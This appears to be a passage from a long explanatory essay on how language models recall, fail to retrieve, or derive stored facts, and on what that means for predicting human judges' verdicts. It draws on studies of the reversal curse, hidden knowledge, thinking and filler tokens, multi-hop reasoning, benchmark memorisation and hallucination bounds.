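WikiProfile's test for knowledge is stricter than predicting judgments requires. It counts a fact as unknown if the model fails on any of the four questions, but to predict Alice's answer, the model needs to recall a fact only once, in response to one wording. By WikiProfile's standard, GPT-5 could not directly recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded. If only the two questions in Wikipedia's own direction counted, the figure would be 17%.

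The high encoding rates are also specific to Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Calderon and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other sources, such as those behind the Massachusetts totals. The encoding test may also overstate how many facts a model has stored. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess, but a hundred words of context must sometimes help a model guess a name it never stored.

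### Rare facts and reversed questions

Retrieval failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%). Without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

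These results complicate the usual explanation that models do badly on obscure subjects because they have no room to store so many rare facts. On Wikipedia's less popular pages, the strongest models seem to fail mostly at recalling facts they have stored. But even those pages are less obscure than a single local report, and a model could easily have failed to store a figure that appeared only there.

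Questions that reverse the order in which a fact was written cause a similar problem. Berglund and colleagues named it the reversal curse in a 2024 paper, after finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order, such as from a band to its bassist, and 74% when the order was reversed. With thinking, the difference shrank from nine points to about two.

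Many researchers think the curse means that a model stores the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that models store it in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. Their evidence is that the difference mostly disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models. But a one-way link could produce the same result. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can go from the band to its bassist, in the usual direction, and check whether the name is Paterson.

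A predictor can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when a claim starts from an unusual detail. "Spending in Massachusetts rose under Romney" names the state and the governor, as an article about the budget would. The claim that "only one governor took a state's budget from $22.47 billion to $27.92 billion" names neither, and a model that had stored both totals might not connect them with Massachusetts.

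### Answers that never come out

Repeated attempts might seem a good way to find out what a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, showed that even 1,000 attempts can miss a fact. They measured knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. If *S*(*q*, *a*) is a score for answer *a* to question *q*, then

*K* = the share of pairs (*a*, *b*), with *a* correct and *b* incorrect, for which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*).

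The score can come from outside or inside the model. The outside scores used only the model's word probabilities, such as how likely it was to produce the answer or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is right. For the inside score, the researchers trained a simple classifier on questions about other facts to tell right answers from wrong ones using the network's internal activity. They define hidden knowledge as how much better the inside score ranks answers than the best outside score does.

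They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The inside score showed more knowledge in every model, by 40% on average, with differences ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list by hand. The inside score then ranked it above every wrong answer on 9% of all the questions, even though the model had never produced it.

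Picking the right spouse from a list is easier than naming one, so it is weaker evidence that the predictor has a usable fact. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that such knowledge may be less hidden than it looks, because a prompt resembling the training text might bring it out. But if *Inside-Out* is right, a predictor that gives a thousand wrong answers may still have the fact stored.

### How thinking helps a model remember

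Thinking helps with the clock angle because the problem takes several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help with naming a bassist. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this with models that can answer with thinking on or off, so the stored facts are the same in both cases. The questions were the 1,000 in *SimpleQA Verified* and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a collection built from simple templates.

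Their main measure was pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. The models without thinking did not catch up within 100 attempts. They should have caught up as *k* grew if thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely. The difference often widened instead, and on *SimpleQA Verified* thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score at some values of *k*.

A high pass@*k* can also come from more varied guessing. WikiProfile can be used to check this, because more varied guessing should make a model less consistent. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think became more consistently right when thinking. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so some of their gains may well have been lucky guesses.

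The gains also don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* need only one fact, and thinking helped with these about as much as with the complex ones. The comparison is imprecise because few of the questions were complex.

#### Meaningless filler

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original. On a single attempt, the share of correct answers rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less than many copies, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode.

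A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes. Filler gives it more computation without adding ideas, and the model apparently uses some of that computation to find the fact. When the model answered without thinking first, it said that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It correctly answered 2018 after its own thinking, which did little more than restate the question and plan a search. It also answered 2018 after long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

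On *SimpleQA Verified*, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined from about 4,000 on. No amount of filler matched real thinking, which scored 0.279 and 0.569 on single attempts. On these figures, filler gave most of the benefit for a single attempt, but the researchers attribute most of the gain over many attempts to what the model wrote.

#### Related facts

The model often wrote out facts related to the question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered directly. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers extracted the list, removed the statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. It then answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

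They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea helps a person remember related ones. It worked on both sets of questions. On EntityQuestions, the model did as well with a short list of its own recalled facts as with its full thinking, which was much longer.

Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the facts it uses to help it recall an answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact in its own thinking in a separate request with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact was true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

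Keeping only the attempts that recalled facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% and from 56.9% to 59.8%. That selection used a search engine to check the facts, so it isn't a closed-book result. A predictor working alone has no such check. If it wrongly recalls that spending in Massachusetts fell in 2006, it may then argue carefully that Alice will accept Romney's claim.

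### Training a model to search its memory

Developers usually train models to reason using mathematics and programming problems. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) suspected that this leaves models worse at retrieving facts they have stored. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised four models' trivia scores by about 0.8 points on average, but lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

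They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions. The model tried various answers, and training rewarded the correct ones, making them more likely. On new questions from the same collection, TriviaQA, its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the much harder SimpleQA.

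The model's thinking hardly looked better. It grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and in many of the newly correct cases the model just reached the answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt remark that the right reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, which doesn't have to be a deduction or make sense to a reader.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models to answer factual questions immediately, without thinking first. They removed every test question about a fact that had appeared in the training questions. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46%, and the other two models gained 13 and 14 points. Prompting the original models to think before answering helped much less.

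To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original models. Training corrected about half of the failures on questions where 9 to 16 of the 128 answers had been right, and 6% to 13% of the failures where none had been right. Within 256 attempts, the original models produced most of the answers that the trained models gave readily, so training had mostly raised the probability of answers the original models could already produce.

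Some of the improvement may come from the models learning what kind of answer is expected for such questions, but gains on other question sets suggest that this isn't the only cause. Training did not reliably help on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right to begin with, because there were almost no correct answers to reward.

### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

A forecast about Romney's claim needs at least two totals and a comparison between them. A model might give either total when asked for it but fail to use both in a single direct answer.

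Researchers study this with questions that take two steps, or hops, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to find the year and use it to find the country, without writing the year down. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a correct answer may not show that the model did this, because it can go straight from "Scarlett Johansson" to "United States" if the two often appear together in the training text. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions where the two names might have appeared together.

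Invented facts avoid the problem because no training text can link them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught such facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible explanation for this pattern. They trained a small model from scratch on made-up facts. It learned every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. The model answered new two-step questions correctly when the second fact had appeared in two-step training, even if the first had not. When it had learned the second fact only on its own, it did no better than chance, however long they trained it.

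This happened because text passes through the model's eight layers in order. The model had worked out the answer to the first step by the fifth layer, so it had to look up the second fact in the layers that remained. But when it learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers learned only to pass the answer on. The second fact was therefore stored in layers that the computation had already passed.

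Running the computation through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, because the second pass made the intermediate answer available to the layers that store the facts. Writing the intermediate answer down should help for the same reason, since the model then processes it as new text, starting from the first layer.

Larger and newer models can do much more of this silently. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Subramani (2026) gave 24 prompts to GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, with thinking turned off. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The questions identified the inventor as the person a city's international airport is named after, and described the city in increasingly roundabout ways.

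| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last step requires knowing only where Einstein was born, which Astra surely knows, yet accuracy fell by two-thirds. The percentages are rough, since they come from 20 attempts at the first and last questions and 50 at the others. Still, missing facts can hardly explain the failures at the bottom of the table, because Astra answered the version about Belgrade correctly every time and the added links are common knowledge.

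Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps, and Sol two or three, when some of the facts are fairly rare. Astra may do better because it passes its work through the same layers more than once, like the repaired model in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI instead credits Astra's greater intelligence. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

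These results also affect how we interpret direct answers. Astra loses less of its reasoning than Sol does when written thinking is switched off, so the measured benefit of thinking may be smaller for Astra for that reason alone.

### What an improvement with thinking proves

Suppose a model working closed-book first estimates a 50% chance that Alice will approve Romney's claim. After thinking, it lowers this to 5%, and Alice does reject the claim. This isn't enough to show that the model had the facts all along and needed to reason about them.

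1. Before thinking, the model behaves like one that has never seen the Massachusetts budget. If we ask it directly for the 2007 total, it may even give a wrong figure. By that test, it has an information gap.
2. The model then improves its forecast by thinking, without looking anything up. The fact was not missing after all.
3. While thinking, the model may have written about Romney's term and the state's other budgets until the two totals came to mind. Once it had them, it needed only to notice that one was larger.
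4. The improvement therefore shows that the model could reduce its error without new facts. It doesn't show that inference was what the model lacked.

We can learn more by giving the model the two totals and having it answer without thinking first. If its forecast is about as good as it was after thinking, the thinking probably served mainly to recall the totals. If it still needs time to think, it also needed to draw inferences from them. Thinking and evidence can both supply the totals, and this overlap is why the split in bits depended on which came first.

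A failure to improve with thinking is equally hard to interpret. GPT-5 had encoded about 12% of the WikiProfile facts but could not reliably recall them, even after thinking. If a model had stored the budget totals in the same way, thinking might not improve its forecast, but the judge's notes would, by supplying information it already had. An observer would then wrongly conclude that the model lacked that information.

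### Is a recall failure one of the two gaps?

Failures to retrieve stored facts are arguably reasoning gaps, because thinking removes about half of these errors in the strongest models without adding any new facts. The tireless thinker also has all of the model's background knowledge at hand, so a model that can't retrieve a fact it has stored falls short of that thinker, just as it would if it hadn't finished a calculation. Even filler text reduces these errors, which suggests that some recall is itself a kind of computation.

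But thinking does not remove the other half, at least in the amounts tested so far, and too much filler makes recall worse. Yang and colleagues also improved recall by training models that never thought before answering. For many facts, a larger thinking budget probably wouldn't close the gap, so it would be misleading to call all of this a reasoning gap.

Someone who has to use a model as it is might prefer to call the failure to retrieve a stored fact an information gap. A fact that never appears in 1,000 answers helps a forecast no more than one the model never saw, and the obvious remedy in both cases is to put the fact in the prompt. On this view, background knowledge should include only what the model can produce when a question calls for it.

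But this makes background knowledge depend on how the question is worded. A fact about Love and Money would count as part of GPT-5's background knowledge when the model is asked for the bassist, but might not when it is asked for the band. Treating knowledge this way would also hide the useful distinction between a stored fact, which a suitable prompt or further training can recover, and a budget published after the model's cutoff, which neither can recover.

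We should treat recall failure as a third case that overlaps with the reasoning gap. If thinking retrieves the fact, the error meets the definition of a reasoning gap, and we can count it as one as long as we don't infer that the model's logic was at fault. Otherwise, the error fits neither definition, because the fact is in the model's background knowledge but more thinking won't retrieve it.

The two-step failures are in the overlap between reasoning gaps and retrieval failures. They are reasoning gaps by definition, because writing down the intermediate answer removes the error. But the small model that Zhang and colleagues analyzed could not finish the inference because it could not retrieve the second fact from the point it had reached.

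## When models recall what people reason out, and derive what people look up

A judge can settle a question by looking up facts or by reasoning, and a model can predict the judge's answer by recalling stored information or by deriving what it hasn't stored. Either of the judge's methods can occur with either of the model's, so there are four combinations.

| | The model recalls | The model derives |
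|---|---|---|
| The judge looks up | A state's spending totals, stored in training | A city's rough population, estimated from its schools |
| The judge reasons | A well-known mathematics problem, stored with its solution | The angle between a clock's hands at an unusual time |

In the examples so far, the model has mostly recalled what the judge looked up, or worked out what the judge worked out. When a model instead recalls the answer to a reasoning problem, we may credit it with reasoning that it can't do. We may also dismiss a question as unanswerable when the model could have derived the figure that the judge looked up.

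### Answer tables

People replaced reasoning with looking things up long before language models existed. Engineers used to multiply large numbers with printed tables of logarithms, which spared them a calculation that someone else had already done. Chess programs use endgame tablebases, which list the result of best play for every position with up to seven pieces. A strong player might need an hour to decide whether White can win such a position, but a program that reads the entry would predict the player's conclusion very well without analysing the position.

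Stored answers help with a new question only if they follow a pattern that the user can exploit. The tablebase has no entry for a position with eight pieces, and its entries for similar positions are poor guides, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw. In a logarithm table, nearby entries do help. If the table lists 0.3010 for 2.00 and 0.3032 for 2.01, their average, 0.3021, is the logarithm of 2.005 to four decimal places.

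### Memorised problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the first 60% of published mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular collection, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's rate was 0%.

The researchers also checked how often the model's continuation contained the right answer. These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averages over 16 attempts at each problem. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year.

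| | Given the whole problem | Given the first 40% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69% | 31% |
| AIME 2024 | 18% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 7% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 10% | 3% |

With more than half of the text removed, which would normally make a problem unsolvable, Qwen still solved most of the AIME 2024 problems it had solved with the full text. On the 2025 competition, held after Qwen2.5's release, it could no longer solve any of the problems it had solved with the full text.

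This is good evidence that Qwen had memorised the questions, but not proof that it had memorised the answers, because it often rebuilt the missing text first and could then have solved the problem afresh. Another experiment makes that less likely to be the full explanation. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning that rewarded its answers at random, which can't teach a model any mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose anyway, partly because it got used to the format of the test. On newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards didn't reliably improve its performance, but rewards for correct answers did. They conclude that the random training had mostly brought out answers already in the weights.

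A correct answer to a memorised problem is no evidence that a model can solve new problems of the same kind. Suppose one model has stored the fact that a clock's hands are 142.5 degrees apart at 1:45, and another can calculate the angle. Both will predict what a careful judge concludes about 1:45. At 1:46 the angle is 137 degrees, and only the second model can be expected to get it right. Testing both models on a thousand more questions whose answers the first had stored would not reveal this difference.

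A model that has memorised an answer may still be able to reason. Results on the new arithmetic problems suggest that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama 3.1, as well as having memorised more of the old problems.

Sometimes a memorized solution contains a detail that reasoning could not supply. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must repair a program so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an option named exactly "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its thinking, GPT-5.2 mentioned the option and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced details of the task and its published repair. OpenAI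 stopped reporting scores on the test.

#### Recall that looks like discovery

Even a record of the model's thinking may not settle whether it recalled a solution or derived it. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports running a research agent in December 2025 on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Thirteen of the agent's solutions were correct and answered the question Erdős had intended. For five of those problems, the agent found a solution that was already published. For three more, it produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one in print.

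The researchers searched the agent's reasoning logs for those three and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions. But the model could have learned them during pretraining, a risk that Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A single solution can also combine recall and derivation. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first Erdős problem known to have an autonomous AI solution and no earlier human one. A forum member with a record of finding overlooked solutions searched for an earlier one and found none, so the model probably didn't recall the result. However, Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain the solution and is also one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

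### Estimating what the judge looks up

Suppose a model remembers that Massachusetts spent $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002 but has no total for 2007. If it assumes that state budgets grow by 5% a year, it gets

22.47 × 1.05⁵ ≈ $28.7 billion,

which is within 3% of the true $27.92 billion. That is easily good enough to predict that Alice will reject Romney's claim, although she had to look the total up. It is the method of the Fermi task, applied to a question that a judge would answer by searching.

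The same assumption would miss the early dip in fiscal 2003, and people may be especially likely to make claims about such exceptions.

*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) compared recall and estimation on real statistics by having models complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many US counties, especially large ones. For several other statistics, its answers clustered around a few values, as a person's might when guessing.

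The researchers then trained a simple linear model to read estimates from the network's internal activity, and tested it on counties in states it had not seen. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the linear model ranked counties much better than Llama's written answers did. It didn't reproduce exact figures, which suggests that the network stored general information about each county rather than a table of statistics, though the experiment can't rule out that the network recalled some figures poorly. Reasoning also helped. QwQ-32B, which reasons before answering, did better than the direct answers of the model it was built from, but not as well as the linear model.

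Estimates are useful for predicting a judge only if the predictor knows how far to trust them. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested models on Fermi questions from school science competitions, where the answer is the nearest power of ten, and found that the models' ranges were too narrow. Asking several models may not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities by multiplying factors such as a population, a rate and a fraction. Combining their estimates had limited benefits because the models shared errors on the same questions.

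### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can also make an inference during training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving five places meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each place, which gave its distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. No statement identified the place or its country, and they added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

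The researchers repeated the training ten times with different names. Without writing out any reasoning, the models correctly identified the city a name stood for 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a typical local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food a probability of 57%. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it received up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of through fine-tuning, again without written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues therefore think the models worked out the locations during fine-tuning rather than when answering the questions.

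The tireless thinker could also identify City 50337 from the distances. A model that had stored the distances but couldn't name Paris would have a reasoning gap, even though the answer appeared nowhere in its training text. But these facts were simple, with thousands of statements pointing to each one, and the models were less reliable on more complicated tasks. Ordinary text rarely contains so much evidence for a single fact. In the WikiProfile tests, under 1% of the facts were ones that GPT-5 hadn't encoded but could still work out by thinking.

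A model may also have the facts it needs but be unable to build on them. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then fine-tuned a model on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and "crab", without stating the rule, and tested it on other places, such as Munich.

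Models did well on some relations and badly on others. They tended to do better when a linear classifier could easily read the original facts from the network's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, this ease of reading had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the new pairs in each of the 11 models, and it was a better guide than how accurately a model recalled the facts. Mehri and Schütze call facts inert if a model can recall them but can't build on them in a given task. The models had to answer at once, so they might have done better if they could first have written that Munich is in Europe.

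### Facts that a model has to read

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call such facts arbitrary in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, meaning that the correct answer to each question is random and independent of the answers to the others. A model that has memorised a million birthdays is therefore no better at guessing the next one.

They proved a lower limit on how often a base model, one that has had only pretraining, will state such facts wrongly. Suppose the training text contains *N* statements of arbitrary facts. The singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

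error ≥ *sr* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur.

If there are 100 million birthday statements and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements, the term that depends on *N* grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

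The limit depends on facts the model has seen once because they indicate how many facts it has never seen, even though it could have memorised the ones it saw. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If you read ten birthday notices, eight about two celebrities and one each about two strangers, then two of the ten are about people who appeared only once, so you can expect roughly one in five further notices to be about someone new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also showed that the limit can't be raised much in general, because a calibrated model that memorised its training facts and made up the rest would be wrong at about this rate.

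The limit doesn't apply to a finished assistant, which can decline to answer or may no longer be calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and gave them no new facts, but it halved the false statements in some cases. A model that declines to give a stranger's birthday has the same information gap as one that invents it.

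#### A birthday and a population

Suppose a model has not read the population of a particular city. If it has read that the city has 12 secondary schools with about 1,000 pupils each, and it knows that about 8% of the country's people are of secondary-school age, it can estimate the population as 12,000 / 0.08 = 150,000.

If this estimate is right to within a factor of two, the city has between 75,000 and 300,000 people. Before the calculation, the model's range might have been 10,000 to 10 million, or about ten doublings. The new range spans two. If each doubling was equally likely at the start, the calculation removed log₂(10/2) ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty.

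The stranger's name, job and home town leave all 365 possible birthdays about equally likely, so the model lacks log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits however long it thinks. The amount of missing information still depends on the model's background knowledge, because a model that had read the stranger's star sign could narrow the birthday to about 30 days.

| Question | How Alice answers | What the model can predict |
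|---|---|---|
| Does the city have more than 50,000 people? | Looks it up | Almost certainly "yes" |
| Does the city have more than 150,000 people? | Looks it up | About 50% "yes" |
| Was the stranger born before July? | Looks it up | About 50% "yes" |

How a judge reached an answer doesn't show how a model will reach it, or whether it can. Alice might spend a minute with a search engine on each of these questions, even though the model could predict only one of her answers. She would also calculate the clock angles at 1:45 and 1:46 in the same way, while a model might recall one and have to derive the other.

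## Why knowing the fact is not the same as predicting the judgment

A model that knows a city's population can use it to predict Alice's answer only if Alice gets the answer right. The 2018 study shows how risky it can be to assume that she will. Evans and colleagues had the correct answer to every question and each person's final probability, and they gave the correct answers to two of their baselines. Clairvoyant predicted that everyone would end at 100% on a true statement and at 0% on a false one. Clairvoyant Mean predicted the average response to true statements for each true statement, and the average response to false statements for each false one.

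| Forecast of the final judgment | Politifact | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| The average response, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Regression on answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same regression, with 97% of slow labels removed | 0.127 | 0.114 |

These are average squared errors, so lower is better. Clairvoyant knew every answer and had the highest error of any method in the study.

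Alice and Bob show how this can happen. On Romney's false claim, Alice ends at 0% and Bob at 70%. Clairvoyant would predict 0% for both, with an error of 0 for Alice and 0.49 for Bob, or 0.245 on average. Always predicting 50% gives errors of 0.25 and 0.04, or 0.145 on average. The best single forecast for the pair is 35%, which has an error of about 0.12 for each. By coincidence, these averages are close to the real ones on Politifact. Predicting the truth outright beats predicting 50% only when the judge ends up more than 75% confident of the right answer.

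Clairvoyant's error is also the judges' own Brier score, because it measures how far their answers were from the truth. On Politifact the judges scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The constant forecast's error of 0.137 means that their answers were typically about 37 points away from 50% (0.37² ≈ 0.137), so many judges must have been confident and wrong.

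We can also work out how far their answers leaned towards the truth. If *c* is the average probability that judges gave to the correct side, expanding the squares gives

Clairvoyant's error = error of always saying 50% + 0.75 − *c*.

So *c* was about 65% on Politifact and 67% on Fermi. A forecaster who knows only the truth should predict roughly that much confidence in the right answer, as Clairvoyant Mean did. Its error was 18% lower on Politifact and 20% lower on Fermi than that of always predicting 50%. The rest of the error came from differences between questions and between people that the correct answer does not explain.

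On Fermi, the regression did even better without access to the truth. It relied mostly on other people's answers, because the researchers had withheld the judge's own medium answer and, four times out of five, the fast one. A predictor can learn from other people's answers, but not from the correct answer, whether a question is easy, baffling or misleading. On some questions people did worse than if they had all said 50%, so leaning towards the truth shifts the predictions for those questions in the wrong direction.

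The last row of the table is the most relevant to fast labels. With 97% of the slow labels removed, the regression relied mainly on fast ones, yet on Fermi it came within 0.003 of Clairvoyant Mean. A few people's 15-second guesses were nearly as useful for prediction as the right answer. On Politifact the right answer was more useful, perhaps because a quick opinion of an unfamiliar claim provides little information, or because the dataset had only about 4.5 judgments per question, compared with 7.8 on Fermi. None of these methods combined the right answer with the labels. A model that learned the facts in pretraining could do so, using the labels to learn about the judges instead of the facts.

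### How a well-informed predictor goes wrong

Suppose a model has stored every Massachusetts total and would give Romney's claim a probability of 2%. If it predicts that every judge will also give 2%, it will sometimes be badly wrong.

The judge may stop early. If Alice had stopped after nine minutes, for example, she would still have been at 25%. Or the judge may trust a poor source, such as a campaign page that lists the programmes Romney cut and leaves out the ones that grew. Even a judge who finds Jacobson's figures may weigh them differently, for instance by giving Romney credit for the slight fall after inflation.

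In these cases the model lacks facts about the judge, such as how long they will spend on the claim, which pages they will open and how strictly they read a politician's words, even though it has all the facts it needs about the budget. A model can therefore have a large information gap on a claim even if it has stored all the evidence for and against it.

The judge may also find something newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Suppose the claim is that a city has more than a million residents. The model outputs the last census figure of 980,000, but the judge finds this year's count of 1,010,000. This is an ordinary information gap about the world, but the model may not detect it because it has a precise figure and no sign that the figure is out of date.

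### The curse of knowledge

An ideal forecaster would ignore extra knowledge when it isn't relevant, but people find this difficult. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber studied how people predict the forecasts of someone who knows less.

Let *I*₀ be what the less informed person knows, and let *I*₁ be what the better informed person knows, which includes all of *I*₀. If *E*(*X* | *I*) is the best forecast of *X* from information *I*, then the law of iterated expectations requires

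*E*[*E*(*X* | *I*₀) | *I*₁] = *E*(*X* | *I*₀).

In words, the better informed person's forecast of the other's forecast should not depend on the extra information. Under the curse of knowledge, it does:

forecast = *w* · *E*(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) · *E*(*X* | *I*₀).

The weight *w* measures the bias. If a predictor knows that Romney's claim is false, has all the evidence that left Alice at 25% after nine minutes, and has a *w* of 0.4, it will forecast 0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 25% = 15%.

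To measure *w*, Camerer and colleagues had 51 business students read reports on eight companies and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in and guessed the first group's average prediction. Their guesses were too close to the actual earnings. Students who did the same task without seeing the earnings showed no such bias.

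One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. In its report, the company mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. To someone who has seen the $3.66, this remark looks like a clue any reader would have used, but someone who hasn't may overlook it. A model that has the Massachusetts totals could similarly treat the words "we actually cut it" as an obvious exaggeration.

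Paying participants a dollar for each accurate guess did not eliminate the bias, and telling participants the right answer after every guess did not reduce it, although these groups were small (19 and 13 people). In a third condition, students bought and sold an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, and trading reduced their bias by about half. The less biased students traded slightly more often, which may have made prices more accurate.

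The law assumes that the predictor has all the information the judge has. A closed-book model usually has less, because it isn't told which pages Alice will open. It has to average over the evidence she might find, so its own estimate of whether the claim is true matters, but only as a guide to what she is likely to find.

### Asking models to know less

Language models show something similar. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had several OpenAI models play the participants in well-known experiments, changing only the participants' names. One experiment asked for estimates of quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's estimates vary widely, but most of the people simulated by the most advanced models gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions (660°C for aluminium). Older models did not do this, and Aher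 and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it. They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, the child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour and got 3,982 hours.

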